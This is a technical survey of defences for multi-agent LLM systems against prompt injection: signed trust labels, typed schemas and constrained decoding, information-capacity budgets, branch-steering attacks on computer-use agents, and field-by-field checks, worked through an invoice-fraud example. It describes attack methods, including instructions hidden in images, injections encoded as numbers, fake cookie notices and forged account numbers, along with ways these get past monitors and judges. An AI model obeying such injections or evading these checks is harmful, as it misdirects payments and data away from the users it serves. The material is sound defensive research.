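An agent that receives a label from another agent needs to know who issued it. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, tested this with instructions hidden in images. When a tool extracts the hidden text, trusted software between the agents and their tools labels the text as untrusted and adds an authentication code made with a secret key. If an agent later changes the text or its label, the code is no longer valid.

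The undefended system leaked data in response to all 24 hidden instructions, a keyword filter missed 62.5% of the attacks, and the authenticated labels stopped them all. Ordinary taint tracking did equally well when one operator controlled all the agents, but failed when a compromised agent relayed the label.

A compromised agent could also use a valid label for the wrong value, for example by presenting a harmless value's authenticated label when it requests a payment to the attacker. Yocam and colleagues' software therefore keeps its own record of where each argument came from and what untrusted text the agent has read, and checks that record before a consequential action.

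The same secret key both creates and checks their codes, so a company that shares it with a supplier also lets the supplier create valid labels. Public-key signatures avoid this. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection such signatures provide. In their system, one agent turned a user's request into a list of requirements, each with a quotation from the request and a condition that software could check. The software signed the list and, after other agents had worked from it, checked the final decision against it. The original runs used a shared-key code, and a later replay with public-key signatures gave identical verdicts.

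When an attacker changed the list in transit, agents based on Qwen3-8B made decisions that violated the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed ones. The signed system prevented these decisions mostly by refusing to act, which left the task unfinished.

Signing did not help when an injection corrupted the list beforehand. One hostile line raised the share of runs that broke the requirements:

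| Model | No attack | Injection before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every list that led to these bad decisions under attack had a valid signature. Extra checks before signing stopped these attacks but also blocked between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues designed the checks around the wording of their own attacks, so a new attack might get past them.

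### Between organisations

Agents from different companies can exchange work through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Chen and colleagues note that A2A lets an agent sign its "card", which describes what the agent does and where to send it work, but has no equivalent protection for messages. The Agentic AI Foundation advises treating the card as untrusted input because it comes over the network and enters a model's context. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) adds a signature to each request as it passes between agents and protects against replay, where an attacker resends an old request. Replay protection matters for payments because a copy of a genuine request still has a valid signature.

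The receiving company also needs to know what a label is based on. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, consider an agent that sends another company a score for how well an action matches the user's wishes. The receiver can accept the score without checking it, try to recalculate it without the original conversation, or ask for the conversation and risk exposing private information. They argue that a bare score is worse than none if the receiver trusts it, because it looks checkable. The same problem arises if a supplier's agent sends an account number labelled "trusted", since the supplier may use that word for anything in its own database.

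Two papers propose sending more than a label. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026), the sending agent would list the evidence it has and what it could not verify. In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026), each value would carry statements about its origin and validity, each with a named issuer, that other parties could challenge later.

If Norwood signs a message containing a new account number, the signature proves that the message came from someone with Norwood's key and that nobody has changed it since. The number could still be wrong, because a thief may have the key or Norwood's own agent may have copied the number from a forged email. The receiving company could still treat the number as external and let a partner's label lower the number's trust level but never raise it.

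## Replacing free text with typed fields

A trust label records where a value came from, but it does not limit what the value can contain. If the privileged model has to read something derived from a stranger's email, designers can require it to fit a typed field, which accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a choice from a list. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a field that accepts only dates.

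### How a schema limits the output

A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields in a handoff and the values each one accepts. Software can check the quarantined model's finished output against the schema and reject it if it doesn't fit. Constrained decoding instead prevents invalid output by restricting which tokens the model can choose at each step.

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that make a model's output fit a schema, describes the procedure. At each step, software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software discards the forbidden tokens, picks one of the rest and adds it to the output. This repeats until the software picks the token that marks the end.

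Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives token $v$ at step $t$, and let $V_t$ be the set of allowed tokens. An allowed token then has the probability

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)},$$

and every other token has a probability of zero.

Suppose a field accepts only "routine" or "needs review", and an injection in an email makes the model likely to write a sentence instead. The model might give 90% probability to the first word of that sentence, 6% to "routine", 2% to "needs" and 2% to everything else. After the software removes the forbidden tokens, "routine" has a probability of 75% and "needs" has 25%. The model can no longer write the sentence, but the attacker's email may still be the reason "routine" is more likely than "needs".

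Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* that the guarantee covers what the software can emit, not whether the output is correct or even complete. They also build the list of allowed values while the model is writing. In one of their tests on database queries, a model that could write any column name produced 90 queries, all of which named a column that did not exist. Limiting that position to the database's actual columns made the error impossible. An invoice system could similarly limit `vendor_id` to the suppliers on file.

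A field's name can affect its value because the model reads the name before generating the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) warns that a schema is therefore not neutral, even when it guarantees valid syntax. A model might answer differently for a yes-or-no field called `payment_approved` than for one called `mentions_approval`. Developers should choose the names before the system reads any untrusted text. They should also forbid extra fields, because any field name the quarantined model invents is free text.

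### Counting what a field can carry

Designers can measure how much choice a field gives an attacker. If a field has $N$ allowed values, its capacity is

$$C = \log_2 N \text{ bits}.$$

A Boolean, which is either true or false, has a capacity of 1 bit. Two scores from 0 to 10 have $11 \times 11 = 121$ combinations, or about 6.9 bits. A 200-character string that uses the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard has a capacity of $200 \times \log_2 95$, or about 1,300 bits.

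The capacities of independent fields add up. For the invoice handoff, with some assumed limits, they are:

| Field | Allowed values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| `vendor_id` | One of 500 suppliers, or none | 9.0 bits |
| `amount` | $0.01 to $5,000.00 | 18.9 bits |
| `due_date` | Any day in the next 365 | 8.5 bits |
| `bank_account` | Any eight digits | 26.6 bits |
| `note` | 200 characters | 1,314 bits |

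The `note` field accounts for about 95% of the total. Replacing its free text with a choice from eight reasons for concern would reduce the field to 3 bits.

A field with low capacity makes it hard to deliver an instruction, because an instruction takes up space, but capacity does not measure harm. The 26.6 bits in `bank_account` are enough to send the money to a thief, while most possible notes would do nothing.

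A field restricted to numbers can still carry a long message. Computers store letters as numbers, and in ASCII the list 80, 65, 89 spells "PAY". A list of 200 such integers could spell a 200-character message, and a single integer of 396 digits could encode one too if the schema sets no maximum.

In the security-log study, GPT-4o mini ignored instructions encoded as numbers, but other models may decode and obey them. A designer can easily remove this risk by limiting both the range of each number and the length of each list. For example, a list of at most five integers from 0 to 10 has 177,156 possible values, so it can carry at most 17.4 bits. The standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers also limits how much a number can encode, but only if software converts the number to that format before the privileged model reads it.

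### Types in FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides untrusted values in variables, can include capacity in its labels. Costa and colleagues put types in order of how much information they can carry:

$$\texttt{bool} \sqsubseteq \texttt{enum["a","b","c"]} \sqsubseteq \texttt{string}.$$

An `enum` is a choice from a fixed list. Each value gets a security label and a type label, and the software joins each kind separately. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean in a decision where it would reject an untrusted string.

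In one example, a user requests that three emails be checked and a calendar event created if any of them proposes a meeting. The privileged model has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads the answer. If it is yes, the privileged model has the quarantined model extract the event's details into a variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading. The emails' senders can therefore influence whether an event is created only through a single bit.

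Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated, because most tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark did not need it. Their results therefore do not show how well typed answers work in practice.

The ordering also doesn't track how many values an agent has read. The join of two Booleans is still a Boolean, so an agent that reads 20 yes-or-no answers can learn up to 20 bits from the attacker's text without its type label changing. With enough questions, the answers could carry as much information as a string.

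### A budget of bits

*Trident* adds a running total. Its privileged model can read only what the design calls control fields, which have a finite set of allowed values. Email addresses, web links and free text stay hidden behind references. Before a task starts, an administrator sets a budget of $\beta$ bits for answers about untrusted text, and each question reduces it by the capacity of the answer:

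| Question to the quarantined model | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Is this true? | 1 |
| Which of $k$ categories does it belong to? | $\log_2 k$ |
| Which of $n$ candidates is it, if any? | $\log_2(n+1)$ |
| How many are there, up to $N$? | $\log_2(N+1)$ |
| Extract a value or write a text that stays hidden | 0 |

In the paper's invoice example, asking whether an email contains an invoice counts as 1 bit, and asking which of three known vendors sent it counts as about 1.6 bits. The amount and a drafted reply stay hidden and add no bits. The software also adds bits for the length of a list, the order of its items and the presence of optional fields, unless the schema fixes them, because an attacker could use any of these to send information.

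A second budget, $\sigma$, covers replies that reveal whether a query or tool call succeeded, since the attacker may be able to cause a failure. With the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and all random choices held fixed, the attacker can select among at most

$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different courses of action by the agent. The proof, which the researchers checked in Lean, does not depend on any language model behaving well.

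The bound is loose in practice. In tests on tasks where what the agent should do depends on the email's content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for success or failure. Even 24 bits in total would allow almost 17 million courses of action. The budgets in those runs were too large to stop anything, and the paper attributes the low rate of successful attacks to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

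The researchers estimated the effect of smaller budgets by replaying the recorded runs. With GPT-4.1, limiting each budget to 32 bits reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. It reduced attack success only from 4.1% to 3.1%, assuming the user approves every request. A budget can therefore keep short answers from adding up to a long message, but it is a poor way to stop an attack that needs only a few bits.

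### Three agents with typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues tested typed fields on tasks where the privileged model needs some information about the untrusted text. In their method, type-directed privilege separation, the quarantined model can send integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a list the developer has vetted. It can combine these in lists and larger records, and put other content in opaque variables. The model provider's structured output feature enforces the schema. The researchers built three agents and an undefended version of each for comparison.

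The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a user's request. Product reviews come from strangers, so the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. The median limits the influence of a single hostile review. If five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and an injection changes one 9 to a 0, the median is still 8. However, an attacker who writes most of the reviews can set the median to any score.

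The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the thread and returns a list of the times the other person offered, each chosen from predefined slots. The privileged model compares them with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or adds the meeting. A separate model, which never reads the thread, writes the reply. The meeting's description and location stay in an opaque variable until software copies them into the calendar.

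When the privileged model reads the calendar to schedule the next meeting, it may see a copied description that a stranger wrote. The experiment would not have revealed this problem because each conversation concerned only one meeting. A label on the calendar entry would let the software keep hiding the description from the model.

The bug-fixing agent needs a more elaborate handoff. The quarantined model reads the bug report and a copy of the code, then sends:

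- the type of bug, from a list of 52
- the scope of the repair, from a list of three
- a list of relevant code regions, each with a file number, a role from a list of eight, and its first and last lines

Software replaces each file number with the file's name. A planning model that has not read the report writes three repair plans from the handoff and a clean copy of the code. A quarantined judge, which has read the report, returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then uses the handoff and that plan to write the repair.

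The shopping test used 500 requests, with five attempts at each, and counted a request as successful if at least three attempts earned full marks. The scheduling test used 100 pairs of simulated people. The bug-fixing test used 180 faults from SWE-bench Lite, after Jacob and colleagues had removed feature requests and set aside 52 other faults for developing the design. These are the results:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed fields |
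|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Typed fields caused no measurable drop in performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or times contain most of what the privileged model needs. In bug fixing, they lowered the success rate by 23.3 percentage points, or 42 of the 180 faults. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of the report's wording, since a reporter's explanation of what went wrong doesn't fit into a file name and a line range. The model still fixed 45.0% of the faults, far more than the zero that Hu and colleagues recorded on a similar set when the quarantined model could send nothing.

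The attack success rates of zero apply only to a narrow set of attacks. Each test used one fixed injection with one goal, either to make the agent leave the product's page, reveal private calendar details or create an extra file. The handoffs could not carry those instructions, so the result mainly confirms that the software enforced the design. No test used an injection written to put false but valid values in the fields. For example, an attacker could report a necessary security check as a bug. The bug type and line numbers would pass validation, and the agent might remove the check.

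### Do numbers and lists fit the guarantee?

An integer with no maximum can encode text of any length, and so can a decimal number written out in full. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain an injected command because a command needs free text, but this doesn't hold for the types they define, which include every integer and every real number.

The paper sets "some small upper bound" on the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks. But in the scheduling and bug-fixing designs, the quarantined model chooses how long the list is, and the paper gives no maximum for either. Both can be true if the model chooses a length within a limit, but the strength of the guarantee then depends on that limit.

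For scheduling, software could remove the need for a separate limit by requiring each slot to appear at most once, in calendar order. The test calendars had nine one-hour slots on each of seven days, so a list drawn from these 63 slots would carry at most 63 bits. If the quarantined model could repeat slots in any order, the list would have no maximum capacity.

The bug-fixing handoff can carry more information. Suppose a repository has 4,096 files of up to 2,048 lines each. A code region then needs 37 bits: 12 for the file, 3 for its role and 11 for each of its two line numbers. Ten regions and the two general fields could carry about 377 bits, equivalent to about 57 characters of text. A model is unlikely to read a list of file names and line numbers as a message, but typed fields are meant to avoid relying on such predictions about the model's behaviour.

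The argument is much stronger if every number has a maximum value and every list has a maximum length. The shopping scores already have a maximum, and software can check line numbers against the length of the file. The remaining risk is misinformation, which Jacob and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

### What one bit can still do

Although a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, it can determine which instruction the agent follows next. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* observes that an injection in a dual-model agent can still make an answer wrong. If the plan pays an invoice when the answer is yes and asks the clerk when it is no, an attacker can get the invoice paid by causing a false yes.

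Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this attack branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the privileged model writes the whole plan before any model looks at the screen, so the plan has to cover whatever might appear. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second quarantined query compares the description with the expected result in the plan. The query returns true or false, which selects a branch the privileged model has already written.

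CaMeL-NOVA's plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Each branch depends on an observation that an attacker might be able to falsify.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with cookie notices. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step that looks for a cookie notice and clicks to dismiss it. The researchers drew a fake notice inside an advertisement. The vision model reported a cookie notice at that position, the agent clicked on it as planned, and the advertisement's link took it to the attacker's site. The plan did not change, and the page contained no instruction addressed to a model. Foerster and colleagues call protecting the plan control-flow integrity and protecting the values in it data-flow security, and a fixed plan provides only control-flow integrity.

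Checking the observations a second time did not solve the problem. One defence compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. It worked on simple advertisements but failed when the attacker could also write that code. Another defence asked an independent model to confirm the answer, but small changes to the advertisement's pixels got past this second check, even at a setting that caused many false alarms.

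### Limiting what each branch may do

COBRA, a newer design, accepts that an attacker may choose the branch and limits what each branch can do. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model writes a branching plan from the user's request and from approved descriptions of websites and tools. If the plan needs a sensitive value that neither the user nor an authorised source supplies, the system asks the user for it.
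2. Ordinary software extracts the branches. The privileged model then lists the destinations, operations and field values that each branch permits, still without having seen any untrusted text.
3. While the plan runs, the quarantined vision model answers questions in a declared format, such as a price or a date, or reports that the information isn't visible.
4. Software evaluates the condition and applies the limits for the selected branch. A branch inside another branch inherits the outer limits, and its own permissions end when the agent leaves it.
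5. Software between the agent and the network compares every web request and tool call with those limits.

COBRA checks web requests instead of clicks because a request identifies the operation, while the same click might open a tab on one page and confirm a bank transfer on another. If a branch permits a price of $40, the software blocks a request that contains $80.

To test the design, Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark called STEER-Bench. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medical doses. Varying the attacks on these tasks gave 199 attacked cases, 74 of which could also run on agents without COBRA's special features:

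| Agent | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model that reads the screen and acts | 67 of 74 | 90.5% |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 65 of 74 | 87.8% |
| COBRA | 0 of 199 | 0% |

COBRA retained 97% of benign utility. Its limits blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 cases without an attack, all involving permissions that changed or combined as the agent moved between branches.

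The 87.8% shows that a fixed plan helps little when nothing checks the values in it. It is less informative about CaMeL, because CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's policies on tool calls. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL and FIDES could enforce the same restrictions on such calls if somebody wrote the right policies. The figure also includes a group of cases in which the attacker changed a value in a request the user wanted, and CaMeL-NOVA failed in 96% of them.

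COBRA's result of zero successful attacks comes from a benchmark that its own designers built around its components. They tested whether the attacks were viable by turning off the relevant protection. 174 of the 199 attacks then succeeded, so the protections were what had blocked those 174.

One weakness is that a language model writes the limits. Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA's limits with correct ones they had written by hand for 30 cases. COBRA's limits gave the right decisions in 28 cases, were too strict in one, and in the other allowed an operation the user had not authorised. The sample is small, but an attacker who can send many invoices would look for cases where the limits are too loose.

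The limits also depend on how precisely the system can describe an operation. For most websites, COBRA has no approved list of operations, so it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, an older benchmark of attacks on web agents, this restriction stopped all five attacks that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With approved lists, COBRA stopped all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a permitted comment, which a list of operations cannot control.

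If the invoice plan pays bills below $500 automatically, COBRA could ensure that this branch pays only accounts the clerk has authorised, and never more than $500 at a time. It would not detect that a $400 bill was false, or that ten of them had arrived in a day, because it neither checks whether a branch's condition is true nor counts repeated operations.

Also, the 97% was measured on STEER-Bench's own tasks. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Much of that loss comes from planning without seeing the screen.

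Requests that leave out a necessary value are harder still, and the 97% figure excludes them. In a follow-up test on 11 such tasks, COBRA asked the user for the missing value every time. When a simulated user supplied it, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks. When the user told it to use the record on file, it stopped safely in all 11 and completed none. A clerk who asks an agent to pay a supplier's registered account is also telling it to use a record on file.

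## Checking the values in each field

A typed field restricts a value's format but doesn't ensure that the value is correct. The `bank_account` field accepts any eight digits, including a number that the quarantined model misread or the number of a thief's account. Even if every field is correct, the company could pay a bill it has already paid. To catch most of these errors, software has to compare the handoff with information from other sources.

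### Valid orders for the wrong meal

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how often valid output has the wrong meaning. Li wrote 300 requests to a restaurant with a seven-item menu. Some customers asked for items the restaurant didn't sell, and others ordered food that conflicted with an allergy they had mentioned. Four open models had to turn each request into a JSON order, reject it or ask for clarification. Each model handled the requests once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the model provider enforcing it.

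An answer was correct only if the decision, every item and every stated restriction matched Li's own answer exactly, so leaving out a default size counted as an error. An unsafe acceptance was an order that the model accepted although the restaurant should not have carried it out. Each cell gives the result with the schema in the prompt, followed by the result with the schema enforced:

| Model | Fits the schema | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
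|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 15.0% / 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 13.3% / 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 45.0% / 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema made every order valid but did little to correct the orders' meaning. In one valid order, for example, Qwen3 put avocado on both bowls when the customer wanted it on one. Gemma's two-point gain was the only statistically clear improvement in correct answers. Unsafe acceptances fell clearly for the two smallest models, though Gemma still accepted 41.7% of all requests unsafely.

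Li scored the orders with a domain verifier, ordinary code that had access to the menu, the ingredients and the correct answers. Of the 1,200 orders written under an enforced schema, it marked 16.1% as unsafe acceptances, all of which had passed the schema check. Li did not test the verifier as a guard in a running system, where it would not have the correct answers. A guard could still reject pineapple on a burger by checking the menu. It could catch an allergy conflict only if the order recorded the allergy correctly, which the models sometimes failed to do.

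Other tests also show that output can fit a schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which tested small models, describes calendar calls that all fitted the schema, although only 48.0% were correct. Every failure had the wrong meeting length; one call had the right date, time, attendee and topic but booked 180 minutes. Accuracy was 43.5 percentage points higher without the enforced schema, so enforcing a schema can make the values worse.

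### When the schema is only in the prompt

Some developers put the schema in the prompt, check the reply with a software library such as Pydantic, and ask the model to try again if the check fails. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested this method on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed the check. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the check 66.1% of the time and accounted for most of the failures. Without it, the overall rate was 9.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5% of the time.

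In 681 of the 1,126 failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in code fences. Removing the fences made only 48.0% of those replies valid. The others broke another rule, usually a length limit, which the first error message had not mentioned.

Verma checked only whether replies fitted the schema, so the true rate of usable replies may be lower. Replies fit the schema more often with providers' own structured output modes. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports that, with these modes, GPT-5.6 fitted the schema in 98.8% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3%. Because some calls still failed, the output is worth checking even when the provider enforces the schema.

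### The order of checks

The checks below begin with the handoff itself and then compare it with other records. Ordinary code can perform all of them:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse the output and reject unknown fields | Broken JSON, or an extra field containing free text | A wrong value in an expected field |
| 2. Convert values to a standard form | One account number written in two ways | A wrong number in the standard form |
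| 3. Check type, range and length | A sentence in a date field, or an amount over the limit | A false amount under the limit |
| 4. Look the value up in a trusted database | An invented supplier | A real supplier that the company owes nothing |
| 5. Find the exact value in the source | A digit that the model misread | A false number that the attacker wrote |
| 6. Compare the fields with one another | A total that doesn't equal the sum of its lines | A forged invoice with correct arithmetic |
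| 7. Compare the call with the user's request | A payment that nobody asked for | Details that the request left open |
| 8. Compare the trust label with the field's required level | An account number taken from an email | A false value from a source wrongly marked as trusted |

The first check depends on the library's settings. By default, Pydantic ignores unknown fields and converts values to the expected type where it can. Ignoring an extra field is safe only if later software uses the checked copy and discards the original JSON. Conversion can also damage a value, such as an account number that loses its leading zeros when it becomes an integer. Settings that reject unknown fields and values of the wrong type avoid both problems.

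Standard forms matter because attackers can write a forbidden value in an unexpected way. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, 2026) built 33 attacks on an agent's tool calls. Some added a recipient to a list, used a web address that resembled an approved one, or wrote a number as text. Simple argument checks let 18 of the 33 through, more careful versions let 6 through, and a monitor that allowed only what the current task needed let 1 through.

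A company might not notice in ordinary testing that simple checks are weak. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran fixed attacks against two real models, 10% of attacks on one model and 21% on the other got past the simple checks, compared with 9% and 22% for the careful checks. The difference appears only when an attacker tries different spellings. The fixed attacks that got past the strictest monitor all came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker wanted it to include a false statement.

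Some values have no single standard form. The date 03/04 means 3 April in some countries and 4 March in others, so the software should hold the payment rather than guess. The software should pass on exactly the value it checked, since any later change would be unchecked.

A database lookup can catch a value that has the right type but is still wrong. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stock-price tool that accepts any text as a company's symbol, including "Apple Inc." when it needs "AAPL". In the paper's test, Gecko's fixed rules caught every error of form, but a helper model caught only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning. Checking against a list of valid symbols would catch the "Apple Inc." error without a model.

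### What source matching proves

For the fifth check, the quarantined model supplies a value and the passage it came from, and software searches the original document for that passage. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a writing tutor of the same name that checks quotations from a student's essay this way. The server silently drops any quotation that doesn't appear exactly in the essay. That is harmless in a tutor, but an invoice system should hold the payment instead, because a missing passage might be a sign of a problem.

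The method suits short, exact values. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes software that checks legal citations by looking for them in the court's judgment. Checking free text would need another model, which could make mistakes of its own.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds two looser searches for values such as invoice totals. One accepts text that is merely similar, and the other looks for the value beside a label such as "Amount Due", which helps to distinguish the total from other numbers on the page. Similarity is a bad test for account numbers, though, because an eight-digit number with one wrong digit still matches in seven places.

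An exact match proves that the model copied the value faithfully, but the value may still be false because the attacker may have written the source. A forged invoice would pass the check. An invoice that lists the right account would also pass if it contained an injection telling the model to report a different one, because the injection has to include the attacker's account number and the search will find it there.

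Checks between fields have the same limit. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* recommends checking that line items add up to the subtotal, that tax and total agree, and that the invoice date comes before the due date. These rules catch a misread digit in a genuine invoice, but an attacker can forge an invoice that passes them.

### When the request leaves out the account

Comparing the values in a tool call with the user's request can catch errors that an agent would otherwise act on. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one value in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Agents rarely corrected the mistake by repeating the call, although code could have found many of the changes by comparing the call with the request.

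Many requests don't contain the value that matters most. Progent derives its rules from the user's request. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and 16 of 288 attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 occurred during two user requests to pay a bill. Neither named the account, so Progent's rules could not exclude the attacker's.

NOMOS instead turns a company's written policy into code. For these tasks, the policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, and no money reached the attacker's account. The same rule blocked payment of a legitimate bill from a new payee. In 8 of the 288 cases, the policy allowed an injected payment because it went to someone the user had paid before.

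*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a system with a more flexible rule. The system generally allows a payment if the user named the account or a read-only tool returned it in a typed field. It blocks payments to accounts that appear only in free text, with a few fixed exceptions, and deletes claims that a payee's account has changed. None of 2,847 attacks using AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded, but two of 144 optimised attacks did in a further test.

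This rule assumes that attackers can write only free text. That assumption fails in the invoice handoff, where the quarantined model copies a number from a stranger's email into a typed field called `bank_account`. The type would make the number look like a record from the bank, so the software also needs to track where the number came from.

### A required trust level for each field

Fan, Li and colleagues designed PACT, a monitor that sets the required trust separately for each argument of a tool call (*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, 2026). If a user asks an agent to email a manager a summary of a web page, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A single rule for the whole call would either block the task or let the page determine the recipient.

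For the value $v_i$ in argument $i$, the monitor requires

$$\tau(v_i) \geq \tau_i^{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{O}(v_i) \cap F_i = \varnothing.$$

Here $\tau(v_i)$ is the value's trust level and $\tau_i^{\min}$ is the lowest level allowed for the argument. $\mathcal{O}(v_i)$ is the set of sources that contributed to the value, and $F_i$ is the set of sources forbidden for that argument. For `bank_account`, the company would put incoming email in $F_i$.

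With correct labels, PACT blocked every attack and no legitimate call in the researchers' small diagnostic tests. On AgentDojo, where software had to infer the labels, it stopped all attacks on the three strongest models. Agents using those models completed 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than with CaMeL. The automatic method identified the origin of values correctly only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools, so a company should specify the origin of its few payment fields by hand. PACT also doesn't check whether permitted content is harmful, such as a false statement in the body of an email.

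### The invoice system in full

Suppose the company keeps purchase orders, which record what its staff have agreed to buy and at what price, and marks each one as paid or unpaid. The clerk asks the agent to pay whatever is due. The software treats this as permission to pay only unpaid orders.

| Field | Required origin | Check | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vendor_id` | The email may suggest it, but the supplier register must contain it | Exactly one active supplier, with an unpaid order | Hold the payment; the clerk chooses the supplier |
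| `amount` | Purchase order | At most $5,000; the invoice total matches its lines and the order | Hold the payment; the clerk sees both amounts |
| `due_date` | Email, within the company's limits | A real date in the next 365 days and after the invoice date | Hold the payment; the clerk sets the date |
| `bank_account` | Vendor record in the supplier register, never the email | The number in the email, if there is one, matches the vendor record | Hold the payment; the clerk calls the supplier on the telephone number on file |
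| `note` | Email, for the clerk only | The quarantined model chooses "none" or one of eight concerns | Any concern holds the payment |

The privileged model never receives the note as text. The software stores the text for the clerk and uses only the concern the quarantined model chose, which can stop a payment but can't approve one. If an injection makes the quarantined model choose "none", the other checks still apply.

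The strict FIDES rule would still label the account and the order untrusted, so the company writes an endorsement in advance that lets the agent pay each unpaid order once, in full, to the account on file. An email can then influence only which real debt the company pays and when.

A company might receive three invoices in the name of Norwood Paper. The register lists Norwood's account as 20817736, and there is one unpaid order for $1,240.00. The first invoice is legitimate. The second is a forgery that arrives before the company has paid. The forger has read Norwood's correspondence and copied everything except the account number, which he has changed to 55904471, and he claims in the note that Norwood has changed banks. The third arrives after the company has paid the first. A dishonest employee at Norwood has sent the same bill again with new dates.

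| Check | Honest invoice | Changed account | Repeated bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3. Form and limits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Supplier register | Pass | Fail: the account doesn't match | Pass |
| 5. Values appear in the email | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Fields agree | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 7. Clerk's request covers an unpaid order | Pass | Pass | Fail: the order is already paid |
| 8. Trust label of the account used | Pass | Pass, because the payment would use the vendor record | Pass |
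| Result | $1,240.00 goes to 20817736 | Payment held | Payment held |

Source matching passes both malicious invoices. For the forgery, the comparison with the register alerts the clerk. Even if that comparison failed, the payment would still go to Norwood's real account because the number in the email never enters the payment call.

A supplier could still bill for an unpaid order without delivering the goods, and every check would pass. To prevent this, the company would also need a delivery record.

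### A second model as judge

A company could instead have a second model read the email and approve the handoff. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in such judges that matters for invoices. In one experiment on recognising correct values in tool calls, the judge's input showed a wrong value but cut off the passage containing the right one. All four judges tested tended to rate the wrong value above the correct one.

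The judges also accepted errors when the input seemed to support them. The researchers showed four judges 59 wrong values, along with passages in which those values appeared. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, but the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two. Across all seven judges in the wider study, acceptance rates were 14 to 51 percentage points lower for correct default values than for correct values that appeared in the conversation.

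A judge that checks a forged invoice without the supplier register may well approve the attacker's account number, because that number appears in the text, and reject the right one. Giving the judge the register would help, but code can compare two account numbers exactly.

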